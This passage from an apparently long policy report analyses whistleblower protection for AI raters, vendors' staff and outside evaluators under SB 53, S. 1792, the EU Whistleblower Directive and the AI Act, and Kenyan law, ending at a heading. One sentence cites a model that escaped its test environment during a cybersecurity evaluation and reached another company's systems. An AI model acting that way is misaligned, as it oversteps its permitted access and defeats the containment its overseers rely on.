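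SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some duties apply only if the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known developers above the first threshold, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI above both. SB 53 does not protect employees of developers below the first threshold, even if their employer's model is dangerous.

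Freelancers and other outsiders can still report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the others. SB 53 does not protect outsiders from losing work because they made a report. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed, so this channel is of little use to a person who wants to stop a dangerous release.

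The penalties also show that whistleblowers were a low priority. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million (an earlier version allowed $10 million) for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. The maximum fine for retaliating against an employee who reports a problem is still the Labor Code's $10,000, one hundredth as much.

### New York

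New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. That September, the California committee described it as protecting contractors as well as employees, with fines of $10,000 for each breach of the whistleblower provisions. The bill was still awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul, and New York governors often negotiate changes before signing. The outcome matters less for a self-employed rater in New York than it would elsewhere, because section 740 already protects freelancers and covers reports of dangers that break no law.

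### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main proposal in Congress is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced in 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Its definition of a "covered individual" includes current and former employees and independent contractors. Covering former contractors matters because a rater may realise what a project was for only after it ends. The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a small developer or a data vendor as well as to OpenAI.

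The bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a covered individual for work, and it expressly includes contractors and subcontractors. A vendor's employee could therefore sue the vendor, but probably not the developer, which pays the vendor rather than the employee. If the developer asked the vendor to take her off a project because of her report and the vendor did so, the vendor would be liable but the developer probably would not.

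A person could report three kinds of problem under the bill:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

In each case, the person only needs to reasonably believe that the problem exists. The third kind has no minimum number of deaths, which makes it much broader than California's test. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Someone who foresaw this would have had trouble showing that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in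 property, but could more plausibly have described it as a specific danger to the public that the company was ignoring.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the phrase would require a whistleblower to show both a danger and a poor response to it, and that a company could cite almost any response in its defence. The burden is lighter than they suggest, because under the reasonable-belief standard the whistleblower would not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate. But the phrase is particularly hard on outsiders, who may see the danger clearly without knowing how the developer responded.

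The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or a member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor, or to someone else at the employer whom the person reasonably believes can investigate or act. It does not protect reports to the press. Because the internal channel covers only a person's own employer, the bill as written does not clearly protect a vendor's employee who writes to the developer's safety team, although that is probably the quickest way to fix a bad rating instruction. Congress could easily copy the July draft of SB 53, which allowed suppliers to report to the developer, or the federal contractor statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, whose wording seems to allow something similar.

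Under the bill, someone who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, they can go to federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies are reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation, legal fees and any other appropriate relief. No contract can waive these rights or require arbitration first. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

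The bill adopts the complaint procedures of an aviation whistleblower statute, which gives workers 90 days to file with the Labor Department, and it sets no different deadline for that first step. A freelancer who spent four months hoping for another project could probably lose the claim, even though the bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit in some cases and ten at most.

### The defence amendment and the Great American AI Act

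S. 1792 was still with the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The House version, H.R. 3460, sponsored by Jay Obernolte of California, was still with the Education and Workforce Committee in March, according to WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

Grassley and Chris Coons of Delaware have therefore tried to attach the protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment, SA 6115, was one of more than 200 that senators submitted on or around 24 June, and it was "ordered to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026). In the Senate, this means the amendment is available for debate, not that senators rejected it. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

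They describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792, but also say it strengthens the bill by extending protection to contractors. The second claim is puzzling because S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. If the amendment keeps the bill's definition of an employer, it would protect a contractor's staff from retaliation by the contractor, but probably not by the developer.

The third federal text, the Great American AI Act, is broader. Obernolte and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the draft includes whistleblower protections, requires third-party audits of frontier developers and overrides certain state AI laws. It had not then been formally introduced. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion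 Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists "independent verification organization" as a defined term.

If the draft became law, more people would presumably work as outside assessors, so their legal protection would matter more. Sayidali and colleagues, writing about the current bills in general, say they protect only the people a company pays. On that reading, an audit firm's employee would be protected against the firm, but an assessor who took no money from the developer would have no protection against the developer.

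### The evaluator gap

Gitau and colleagues examined this problem in S. 1792 in July 2026. Their example is a researcher at an independent testing organisation that has an unpaid partnership with a developer. The researcher might discover that the developer had published only its good results, set up a test to understate a model's abilities, or released a model despite warnings. The researcher has neither a job nor a contract with the developer, so Gitau and colleagues conclude that, on a plain reading, the bill gives the researcher no protection against the developer.

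A lawyer could argue that the bill also bars a developer, as an employer, from discriminating against people who work for other organisations. The bill forbids any "employer" to discriminate against "a covered individual", but elsewhere it says "the employer of the covered individual" when it means a person's own employer. However, the ban concerns the terms and conditions of a person's work, which the developer does not set for a researcher at another organisation, so relying on this argument would put the researcher's career at risk.

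The most important change in the AIWI and CARMA proposal would protect anyone whom an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The proposal would also treat as an employer any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract, whether or not it pays for that work. It would replace "individual" with "person" so that organisations are also covered, and it would let people who don't fit the Labor Department's process go directly to court.

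Covering organisations is important because retaliation can fall on the organisation rather than the person who made the report. If a developer cut off a testing nonprofit's access because one of its researchers made a report, the researcher might keep the same job and salary, and so have little to sue over. The nonprofit would have no claim for the lost access unless the law treated it as a covered person.

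Gitau and colleagues cite 41 U.S.C. 4712 and *Lawson* as precedents, but they overstate the similarity when they call the evaluator's situation directly analogous to *Lawson*. Lawson and Zang sued the firms that employed them, and S. 1792 already gives a contractor's employee the right to sue their own employer. The evaluator needs a claim against a company that does not employ them, which neither *Lawson* nor section 4712 clearly provides.

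Congress left the coverage of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act unclear, and the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, according to Senators Chuck Grassley and Patrick Leahy, who protested. Many of those workers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company rather than the public company itself. In 2010 Congress amended the law to cover subsidiaries. Some of the dismissed cases were no doubt weak, but the episode is a good reason to settle who is covered by an AI whistleblower law before the first cases arrive.

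The proposal still has gaps. S. 1792 bans discrimination in the terms of someone's work, so its list of forbidden acts should also include withdrawing access to a model. Reinstatement and back pay are of little use to an unpaid tester, although a court might order the developer to restore access as "any other appropriate remedy". The proposal also requires a written agreement and a non-public system, which excludes academics who test released models on their own initiative. In August, Sayidali and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the July proposal, listed these academics among those the bills fail to protect.

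### The case against wider coverage

One objection is cost, since giving contractors the address of a reporting line is easy but answering their reports takes staff time. SB 53 requires a large developer to run an anonymous reporting process, send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and report to its board every quarter. A developer that had to do this for tens of thousands of raters, whose complaints are mostly about pay, would need a team to find the few safety reports among them. This is a good argument against requiring developers to offer every rater the full process, but a poor one against protecting raters from retaliation, which S. 1792 would do without requiring any company to set up a channel.

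Companies also worry about leaks. In a letter on SB 53 quoted by the California committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk assessments that developers send to the state. Their warning concerned company filings, but whistleblowers' reports could contain equally sensitive material, and protecting more people would mean more such reports. SB 53 deals with this partly by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law. It also directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on.

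The statutes and bills protect reports to officials and internal contacts, not to journalists, so covering more people would not by itself give anyone a right to publish. Gitau and colleagues would weaken this safeguard by also protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Companies would accept wider coverage more readily without that proposal.

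The same letter called the idea of a substantial danger "inherently subjective" and argued that researchers may reasonably disagree about what is risky. A contractor about to lose a project could also make a report to gain a legal claim. According to LawAI, one advantage of SB 53's narrow definition is that the people responsible for safety are likely to make better-informed reports. A rater who sees a hundred bad answers may not know that the developer has already fixed the problem.

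S. 1792 gives employers some protection against weak claims. A whistleblower must reasonably believe the reported problem exists and show that the report contributed to the retaliation. Under the aviation procedures that the bill adopts, the employer wins if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Labor Department can make a worker who files a complaint in bad faith pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, though this is too little to deter many people.

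Another proposal from Gitau and colleagues would make the problem of weak claims worse. The law would presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This is sensible for salaried staff, who rarely lose their jobs in any given three months. But on a platform where projects last a few weeks, almost every rater who made a report would lose a project within 90 days, and the platform would have to explain each case. A fairer version for piecework might apply the presumption only if the worker lost a project that continued with other people.

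The trade groups also argued that existing law is enough. They said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", but section 806 of that Act contains no such protection. They also relied on California's general statute, which does not cover genuine independent contractors.

A more serious problem for the AIWI and CARMA proposal is that developers choose whether to let most outside evaluators in. If evaluators could sue over losing access after making a report, a cautious developer might invite fewer of them or give them less to see. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. Protection for evaluators therefore works best alongside a duty to let them in. Mandatory audits like those in the Great American AI Act would reduce the effect because the developer could not avoid the risk by inviting nobody, although it could still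 choose the most accommodating auditor.

### The five people in the example

The table shows how SB 53 and S. 1792 would apply to the invented case of the false safety ratings. It assumes that the developer is large enough to be covered by SB 53 and that each person reports to an authority allowed by the statute or bill. "Against" shows whom the person could sue for retaliation.

| Person | SB 53, with California's general law | S. 1792 as introduced | S. 1792 with the AIWI and CARMA changes |
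|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance chemist, California | Only if a court finds the chemist is really an employee | Yes, against the developer | Yes, against the developer |
| Agency worker, California | Yes for the false report; for the danger itself, only if the developer counts as her employer | Yes, against the agency | Yes, probably against both |
| Vendor's employee, Texas | No | Yes, against the vendor | Yes, probably against both |
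| Subcontractor's worker, Nairobi | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Evaluator, California | For the false report, against the nonprofit | Yes, against the nonprofit | Yes, against both |

S. 1792 would help the chemist most. The chemist would no longer need to establish employee status or know that the developer had sold the model to a federal agency. An order to mark working recipes for poison as safe would very clearly be a failure to respond to a danger. SB 53 would protect the chemist only if a court treated the chemist as a covered employee and the recipes created a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The recipes would not count if similar instructions were already public.

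S. 1792 would give the vendor's employee in Texas federal protection that did not depend on shareholders or government contracts. The bill protects people who report a problem, but does not expressly protect someone who only refuses to take part in one. If the vendor fired her for quietly declining to return the honest ratings as errors, she might have no claim, but she probably would if she had first told her manager in writing why the order was dangerous. Gitau and colleagues want to protect refusals as well, but only where the person reasonably believes that the order would break federal law or a state law on AI.

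The worker in Nairobi would also find it easier to meet S. 1792's test for what can be reported, because someone who has never heard of the safety report can still have good reason to believe that an order to hide dangerous answers is dangerous. But the bill may not protect this worker, since it does not mention work done abroad and US courts usually presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States.

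The evaluator's position is harder than the table suggests. The separate tests showed that about 9 per cent of answers were unsafe, but not what the developer did about it. The developer could say that it fixed the model between the evaluator's tests and its own, so it had responded to the danger and the evaluator had tested an older version. The evaluator would need enough information to reasonably doubt that explanation, and the developer decides how much to share.

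## Foreign laws that protect suppliers' workers

Most US whistleblower laws base protection on who employs a person, while the European Union bases it on how the person got the information. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, someone who learns through their work that an organisation is breaking EU law can qualify for protection even if that organisation has never employed them. Each member state had to pass its own law to carry out the directive, so a worker in court normally relies on the national law.

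### Whom the Directive covers

Article 4 of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires national laws to protect, at a minimum, employees, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers", among others. This includes freelance raters, a data vendor's quality reviewers and the staff of the vendor's subcontractors. Protection continues after the work ends. It also covers people who learn of a breach while negotiating for work, such as an expert who sees a troubling instruction in a trial task.

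The definition of a reportable breach covers breaches in the worker's own organisation and in other organisations the worker deals with through the job. It also covers future breaches that are very likely to happen. A vendor's employee can therefore report the developer, even before it releases a dangerous model.

In the preamble to the EU Whistleblower Directive, the European Parliament and Council explain that people need protection when they depend economically on someone who could punish them for reporting. They add that suppliers are often closest to the evidence that a product is unsafe. The reasoning about economic dependence excludes bystanders, because nobody can take work away from them. An academic who tests a released model without any dealings with its developer may therefore have no protection, and the US bills have the same gap.

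The Directive protects a narrower range of reports than some US laws do. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security. It does not cover a danger that breaks no rule, whereas New York law and S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill in Congress, can. It does, however, cover conduct that complies with the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Workers need only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope, and their motives are irrelevant.

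Most of data workers' public complaints are about pay and conditions, which fall outside the areas listed in the Directive. The Directive required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider adding working conditions when it reviewed the law.

### Where a supplier's worker can report

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. Article 8 requires them to open the channel to their own workers, but lets them choose whether to open it to freelancers and suppliers' staff. The preamble's recommendation that companies accept reports from suppliers as far as possible is not binding. A developer can therefore lawfully turn away a vendor's rater who writes to its reporting line.

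This would do more harm if people had to report internally first. Article 10 lets anyone the Directive covers go straight to a public authority, which must normally respond within three months, or six in justified cases.

Some of these workers may not know that any channel exists. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), lists reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year and publishing it on the company's website as examples of good practice. Publication is more useful to a vendor's staff, who are unlikely to receive the developer's annual reminder.

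The Directive also protects people who go public, which S. 1792 does not. Article 15 allows this in three situations:

- The person reported to an authority, whether or not they reported internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
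- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

A false safety figure published a few weeks before a release could meet the second condition, because the model would be out before the authority's three months had passed. But Koivula and Koch, in a guide for people thinking of reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act, warn that member states have implemented this article differently and often treat publication as a last resort. A worker who can wait even a few days would be safer telling an authority first.

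### Proving retaliation

Article 19 bans all forms of retaliation. Some of its examples can affect people who are not employees, including cancelling a contract for services, causing a loss of business and blacklisting someone across an industry.

The EU's rule on proof may help contractors even more. A worker has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove that they had justified grounds. Gitau and colleagues proposed a similar presumption for the United States, but only for the first 90 days after a report, whereas the EU's has no time limit.

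If Katya, the writer whose Mercor project ended within days, had worked in the EU and made a report just before the cancellation, the company would have had to explain why her work stopped. If it had cancelled the project for everyone, it could easily have shown that, but it would have needed a stronger explanation for removing only her.

A developer could also punish the vendor by moving its contract elsewhere. The Directive extends its protections, "where relevant", to organisations that a whistleblower owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work, and the preamble lists business boycotts as a form of indirect retaliation. A vendor could therefore have its own claim, but it may not benefit from the presumption of retaliation, because that clause mentions only harm to the person who reported.

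National law must provide full compensation, and workers cannot sign away their rights, even in an arbitration agreement. Member states must also penalise retaliation and knowingly false reports, but the Directive lets them set the size of the penalties.

### The AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The protection began on 2 August 2026, the date the Commission had announced, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

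Just before that date, on 24 July, the EU published a regulation amending the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026) doesn't change Article 87 or its starting date, but it postpones most duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems linked to certain regulated products.

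That delay matters to data workers because one of the postponed duties is to train high-risk systems on data that meets quality standards. An annotator who reports careless labelling for such a system today may have no breach to report, since the rule does not yet apply. A breach that is very likely to happen can also count, but that is hard to argue a year in advance.

The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's power to enforce the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*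 (2026). A person who reports that a frontier developer faked its safety tests can therefore cite a legal duty that the Commission has the power to enforce.

Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a risk would qualify if it came only from a model that the developer used internally. They also expected some member states to be slow to add the AI Act to their national whistleblower laws. A worker in one of those countries might have to persuade a court to read an older national law in line with Article 87, or argue that the report also concerned something the Directive already covered, such as product safety or personal data. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the whole AI Act is product-safety law, which would mean that the Directive covered it all along. The Commission evidently disagreed, and the question now matters mainly to anyone who reported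 before August and lost work over it.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes the channel as open to people "professionally connected" to the developers that the office regulates. AIWI interprets this to include contractors and suppliers. It also includes people outside the EU, though they do not get the EU's protection against retaliation.

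Whistleblowers can write to the AI Office anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The inbox suits data workers, who often know only part of the story and may need an investigator to ask the right question. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. AIWI reports that three dedicated staff receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI, which is not neutral because it advised on the channel's policies, calls the framework promising but unproven.

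The AI Office has two other complaint routes, but PPC Land's account suggests that neither would suit a rater with evidence about a general-purpose model. Both require complainants to give their names. The general complaints tool excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models, and the other route is open only to companies that build products on someone else's model.

Before the channel opened, Koivula and Koch expected reporting to a national authority to give the strongest legal protection. That advice seems too cautious in countries that have implemented the Directive properly, because Article 6 gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities.

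The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on how many people have used it. Some people may have avoided using it in its first eight months, because the law did not yet clearly protect those who reported breaches of the AI Act.

### How member states have carried out the supplier clause

All 27 member states now have a whistleblower law, but none fully complies with the Directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The supplier clause is one area where they fall short. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024) found that several states had left out categories such as contractors, suppliers, volunteers or trainees. A few had also replaced the Directive's open-ended list with a closed one, which would give their courts less room to add groups the legislature had missed.

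The omission may harm data vendors' staff less than it seems to, because a vendor's employee is also an ordinary worker, and most states cover workers. If the national law also covers breaches at organisations other than her employer, she can still report the developer and sue the vendor if it fires her for doing so. She would have more trouble suing the developer, because without the supplier clause the national law does not clearly connect her to it.

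The Commission took several countries to court for passing their laws late, and some paid large fines. But as of April 2026, it had not acted against any country over the content of its law. A worker whose country left suppliers out of its law therefore cannot expect a quick correction.

Even a well-drafted law can be hard to use. Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* summarises a study of the national laws. The study found that many countries ban retaliation broadly but do too little to ensure that whistleblowers can win and recover their losses. It also found national loopholes, absent from the Directive, that limit when and to whom people may report. These particularly affect "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their job. Raters and outside evaluators are especially exposed because they are paid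 to flag bad answers. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, wants the Commission to strengthen protection against indirect retaliation and set minimum standards for enforcement. Both would help contractors, since a developer can often act against them only through someone else.

Official statistics cannot show how often suppliers' workers use these laws, or whether Article 4 has led many contractors to report who would otherwise have kept quiet. Member states send the Commission figures on the reports that authorities receive, the investigations that follow and the money involved, but only if they hold those figures centrally. They do not have to record whether the person who reported was an employee, a freelancer or a supplier's worker. The figures also leave out reports made inside companies.

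### The five people in the example

Suppose the five people in the hypothetical case all work in an EU country that has fully implemented the Directive, and where the developer is about to offer its model. Marking poison recipes as safe would be good evidence that the developer was failing in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Each of the five reports to the AI Office or a national authority and then faces retaliation.

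| Person | Why the Directive covers them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance chemist | Self-employed | Few; the developer must justify ending the contract |
| Agency worker | Worker employed through an agency | Deciding whether the agency or the developer caused the harm |
| Vendor's employee | Worker at a supplier | Refusing the order is not in itself a report |
| Subcontractor's worker | Worker at a subcontractor | Cannot name the developer |
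| Evaluator | Worker in contact with the developer through the job | Uncertain whether losing access to a model counts as retaliation |

The chemist gains the most compared with US law. They do not have to prove employee status, know about a sale to the government or show that the report caused the developer to end the contract.

The developer might get someone else to retaliate against the agency worker or the vendor's employee. The Directive's definition of retaliation includes indirect acts and is not limited to acts by employers, so either worker could try to sue the developer. But whoever "has taken the detrimental measure" must justify it. If the vendor removed its employee at the developer's request, each company could say that the other had taken the measure.

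As under S. 1792, the vendor's employee cannot rely on protection if she refuses work without reporting her objection. It is safer for her to send the objection through the vendor's official channel or to an authority, because a country with strict rules on internal reporting might not treat an email to her manager as a report.

The nonprofit that employs the evaluator could bring a claim if the developer cut off its access to the model. The preamble lists refusing to provide services as an example of indirect retaliation, and access for testing is arguably a service. A court would still have to accept that argument and decide what the lost access was worth to an organisation that may not have been paid for its work.

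The subcontractor's worker has a much stronger case here than in Nairobi. Reasonable suspicion is enough, and the worker knows firsthand that someone ordered raters to mark dangerous answers as safe. The worker can name the subcontractor and perhaps the vendor, and an investigator could use those names to trace "the client". But the worker may have no reason to think that the order broke EU law, since the unnamed client might be testing a research model that it never meant to release.

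## Overseas workers and the reach of US law

Suppose the worker in Nairobi from the invented example reads a news story about the developer's safety report, recognises the project and learns who "the client" is. The worker tells the SEC and California's attorney general that someone ordered raters to mark dangerous answers as safe. The developer complains to its US vendor, the vendor complains to the Kenyan firm, and the firm dismisses the worker. The worker could try to rely on US federal law, California law or Kenyan law. The worker could sue either the Kenyan firm or the developer, which wanted the worker dismissed.

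### The presumption against extraterritorial reach

A law has extraterritorial reach if it applies to people or conduct outside the country that made it. US courts presume that an act of Congress has no such reach, partly because applying US law abroad can cause friction with other countries and partly because Congress usually has domestic problems in mind. Congress can override the presumption, but it must do so clearly, and general words such as "no employer" or "any employee" are not enough.

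Courts apply the presumption in two steps. They first ask whether Congress clearly indicated that the provision applies abroad. If it did not, they identify the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and ask whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If it did, the case can proceed even if other conduct occurred abroad. A whistleblower who works abroad therefore wants the focus to be fraud on American investors, while the company wants it to be the whistleblower's job.

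The earliest appeals ruling on this point under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the First Circuit's *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006). Ruben Carnero, an Argentine living in Brazil, worked for two Latin American subsidiaries of a Massachusetts medical equipment maker. He told the parent company that its subsidiaries had created false invoices and inflated their sales, and he lost both jobs. The court was willing to assume that he counted as the parent's employee and that the firings were retaliation, but it ruled against him because section 806 does not mention work abroad.

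The court found other signs that Congress had only domestic cases in mind. Congress had expressly extended a criminal ban on retaliation to conduct overseas in the same Act, so it knew how to give a provision that reach. It had also given the Labor Department just 60 days to investigate a complaint, and no powers or resources to investigate abroad. The court conceded that Carnero's argument had "some force", since fraud at a foreign subsidiary can hurt American investors as much as fraud at home. The ruling stood because the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to WilmerHale's *Recent Rulings Increase Clarity on SOX Whistleblower Law*.

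The D.C. Circuit decided *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022) on the second step. Christopher Garvey, an American lawyer for Morgan Stanley in Tokyo and then Hong Kong, reported suspected breaches of US securities law to his superiors in New York. He said he then had his pay cut and was advised to find another job, and he resigned. Garvey argued that managers in the United States had directed the retaliation and that the fraud affected American markets. The court held that the focus of section 806 is the employment relationship, so the place of work and the terms of the contract matter most. Garvey worked only in Asia, under a contract governed by Hong Kong law.

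The Second Circuit established in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014) that the Dodd-Frank Act's retaliation clause has the same limit. Liu, who lived in Taiwan, was a compliance officer for the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, a German company. He reported suspected bribery of officials in China and North Korea, and said that Siemens demoted and then fired him. His only link to the United States was Siemens's share listing in New York, and the court called the case "extraterritorial by any reasonable definition".

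Later rulings have strengthened this position. The most relevant to data workers is *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* (reproduced on FindLaw), decided in 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Tayo Daramola worked remotely from Montreal for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary, managing software projects for colleges in Texas, Utah and Washington under supervisors in the United States. He told Oracle and the SEC that he suspected the company of defrauding customers, and Oracle removed him as project manager. The court held that his job was in Canada because he lived there and worked for a Canadian company under Canadian law. It gave no weight to his use of servers in California, because so much online work passes through American servers that counting them would make the presumption against applying US law abroad almost meaningless.

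Daramola also lost under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. California courts presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, and they have refused to apply its labour laws to work a non-resident does elsewhere, even when that work concerns people in California. The rater in Nairobi is in a very similar position.

Carnero also brought state-law claims in federal court, suing only the American parent. The court dismissed them because his Argentine employer had to be a party, and the court could not hear a state-law dispute with Argentines on both sides. A Kenyan worker who sued only the developer in federal court could face the same problem.

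The D.C. Circuit suggested, however, that an overseas worker's relationship with an American parent company might be "so intertwined" that the case would count as domestic, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The worker in Nairobi could point to the developer's guidelines, its software and its order to change the ratings. But Carnero alleged close control from Massachusetts, Daramola had American supervisors, and both worked for firms in the same corporate group as the company they sued. The Nairobi worker's employer is an independent firm that has no direct contract with the developer, so the argument would probably fail.

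*D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially*, an article on the Transnational Litigation Blog, notes that *Garvey* reveals a gap in protection at American firms with operations abroad. The gap probably extends beyond investor protection, because the False Claims Act's retaliation clause does not mention work abroad either.

### What the AI bills would change

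S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill in Congress, would probably fail the first step of the test. It does not mention work abroad, and defining an employer as someone in commerce would not extend it overseas. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to apply a civil rights law overseas even though the law's definition of commerce included trade with places outside the United States. The bill also uses the same aviation complaint procedures as section 806, and the First Circuit treated those procedures as evidence that Congress was thinking only of domestic cases. The defence amendment is nearly identical to the bill, so it would probably have the same limit.

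At the second step, a freelancer in Nairobi might have a stronger claim than the firm's employee. S. 1792 covers independent contractors, and a freelancer who dealt directly with the developer under a contract governed by California law would have no foreign employer or foreign contract to weaken the claim. But the work would still take place in Kenya, and courts have given great weight to where the work is done.

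The AIWI and CARMA proposal would make it easier to treat the developer as the worker's employer, but this may not be enough. In *Carnero*, the court assumed that the plaintiff was the American company's employee and still dismissed his case.

Congress could solve the problem by adding one sentence, as it did for the criminal ban on retaliation. The objection is that Kenya, not the United States, should regulate Kenyan jobs. The First Circuit quoted a Senate report's statement that no nation may "impose its labor standards on another country". The age discrimination law discussed in that report extended overseas only to US citizens working for American companies or their subsidiaries. A narrower amendment could forbid an American developer from causing anyone, anywhere, to lose work because of a protected report. The developer would usually make that decision in the United States, so a court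 could more easily treat the case as domestic. Kenyan law would continue to govern the Kenyan firm.

The criminal ban already gives the worker some protection. Under it, intentionally harming a person, including by interfering with their livelihood, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. It covers people who are not employees, and it could apply to a developer as well as to the firm that fired the worker. But only a prosecutor can enforce it, and the report must concern a federal crime, such as using the false figure to defraud investors. It would not protect a worker who reported only that a model was dangerous.

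### Kenyan employment law

Kenyan law gives the worker a clearer claim against the Kenyan firm. Under the Employment Act 2007, an employer must prove a fair reason for a dismissal, and an employee's complaint against the employer is not a fair reason unless it was irresponsible and unfounded. The firm might argue that the worker complained about the developer, not the firm. Its own part in changing the ratings would weaken that argument, and it would still have to prove some other fair reason. The Act caps compensation for unfair dismissal at twelve months' pay.

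The claim is weaker if the developer takes its business away instead of demanding a dismissal. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that the data vendor Sama announced the layoffs after Meta ended a contract with it. Sama used the Employment Act's redundancy procedure, which requires notice and severance pay. Whether a redundancy is lawful depends on whether the job has gone and the employer followed the procedure, not on why the client left.

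Kenya's Bribery Act protects people who report bribery, but it would not protect someone who reports false safety ratings. Drafts of a broader Whistleblower Protection Bill have circulated since at least 2013. The proposal grew out of efforts against corruption, and a law limited to corruption or public office would do little for AI data workers. To help the worker in Nairobi, the bill would have to cover dangers from private companies' products and forbid retaliation by a client as well as an employer.

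Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side in the courts. If so, it would be hard to persuade the government to support a law that exposed foreign clients to more lawsuits. Judges may be more receptive to outsourced workers. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a recent ruling gave these workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. A union could negotiate protection for workers who report safety concerns as part of such an agreement, without waiting for parliament.

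### Whether Kenyan courts can hear a case against the developer

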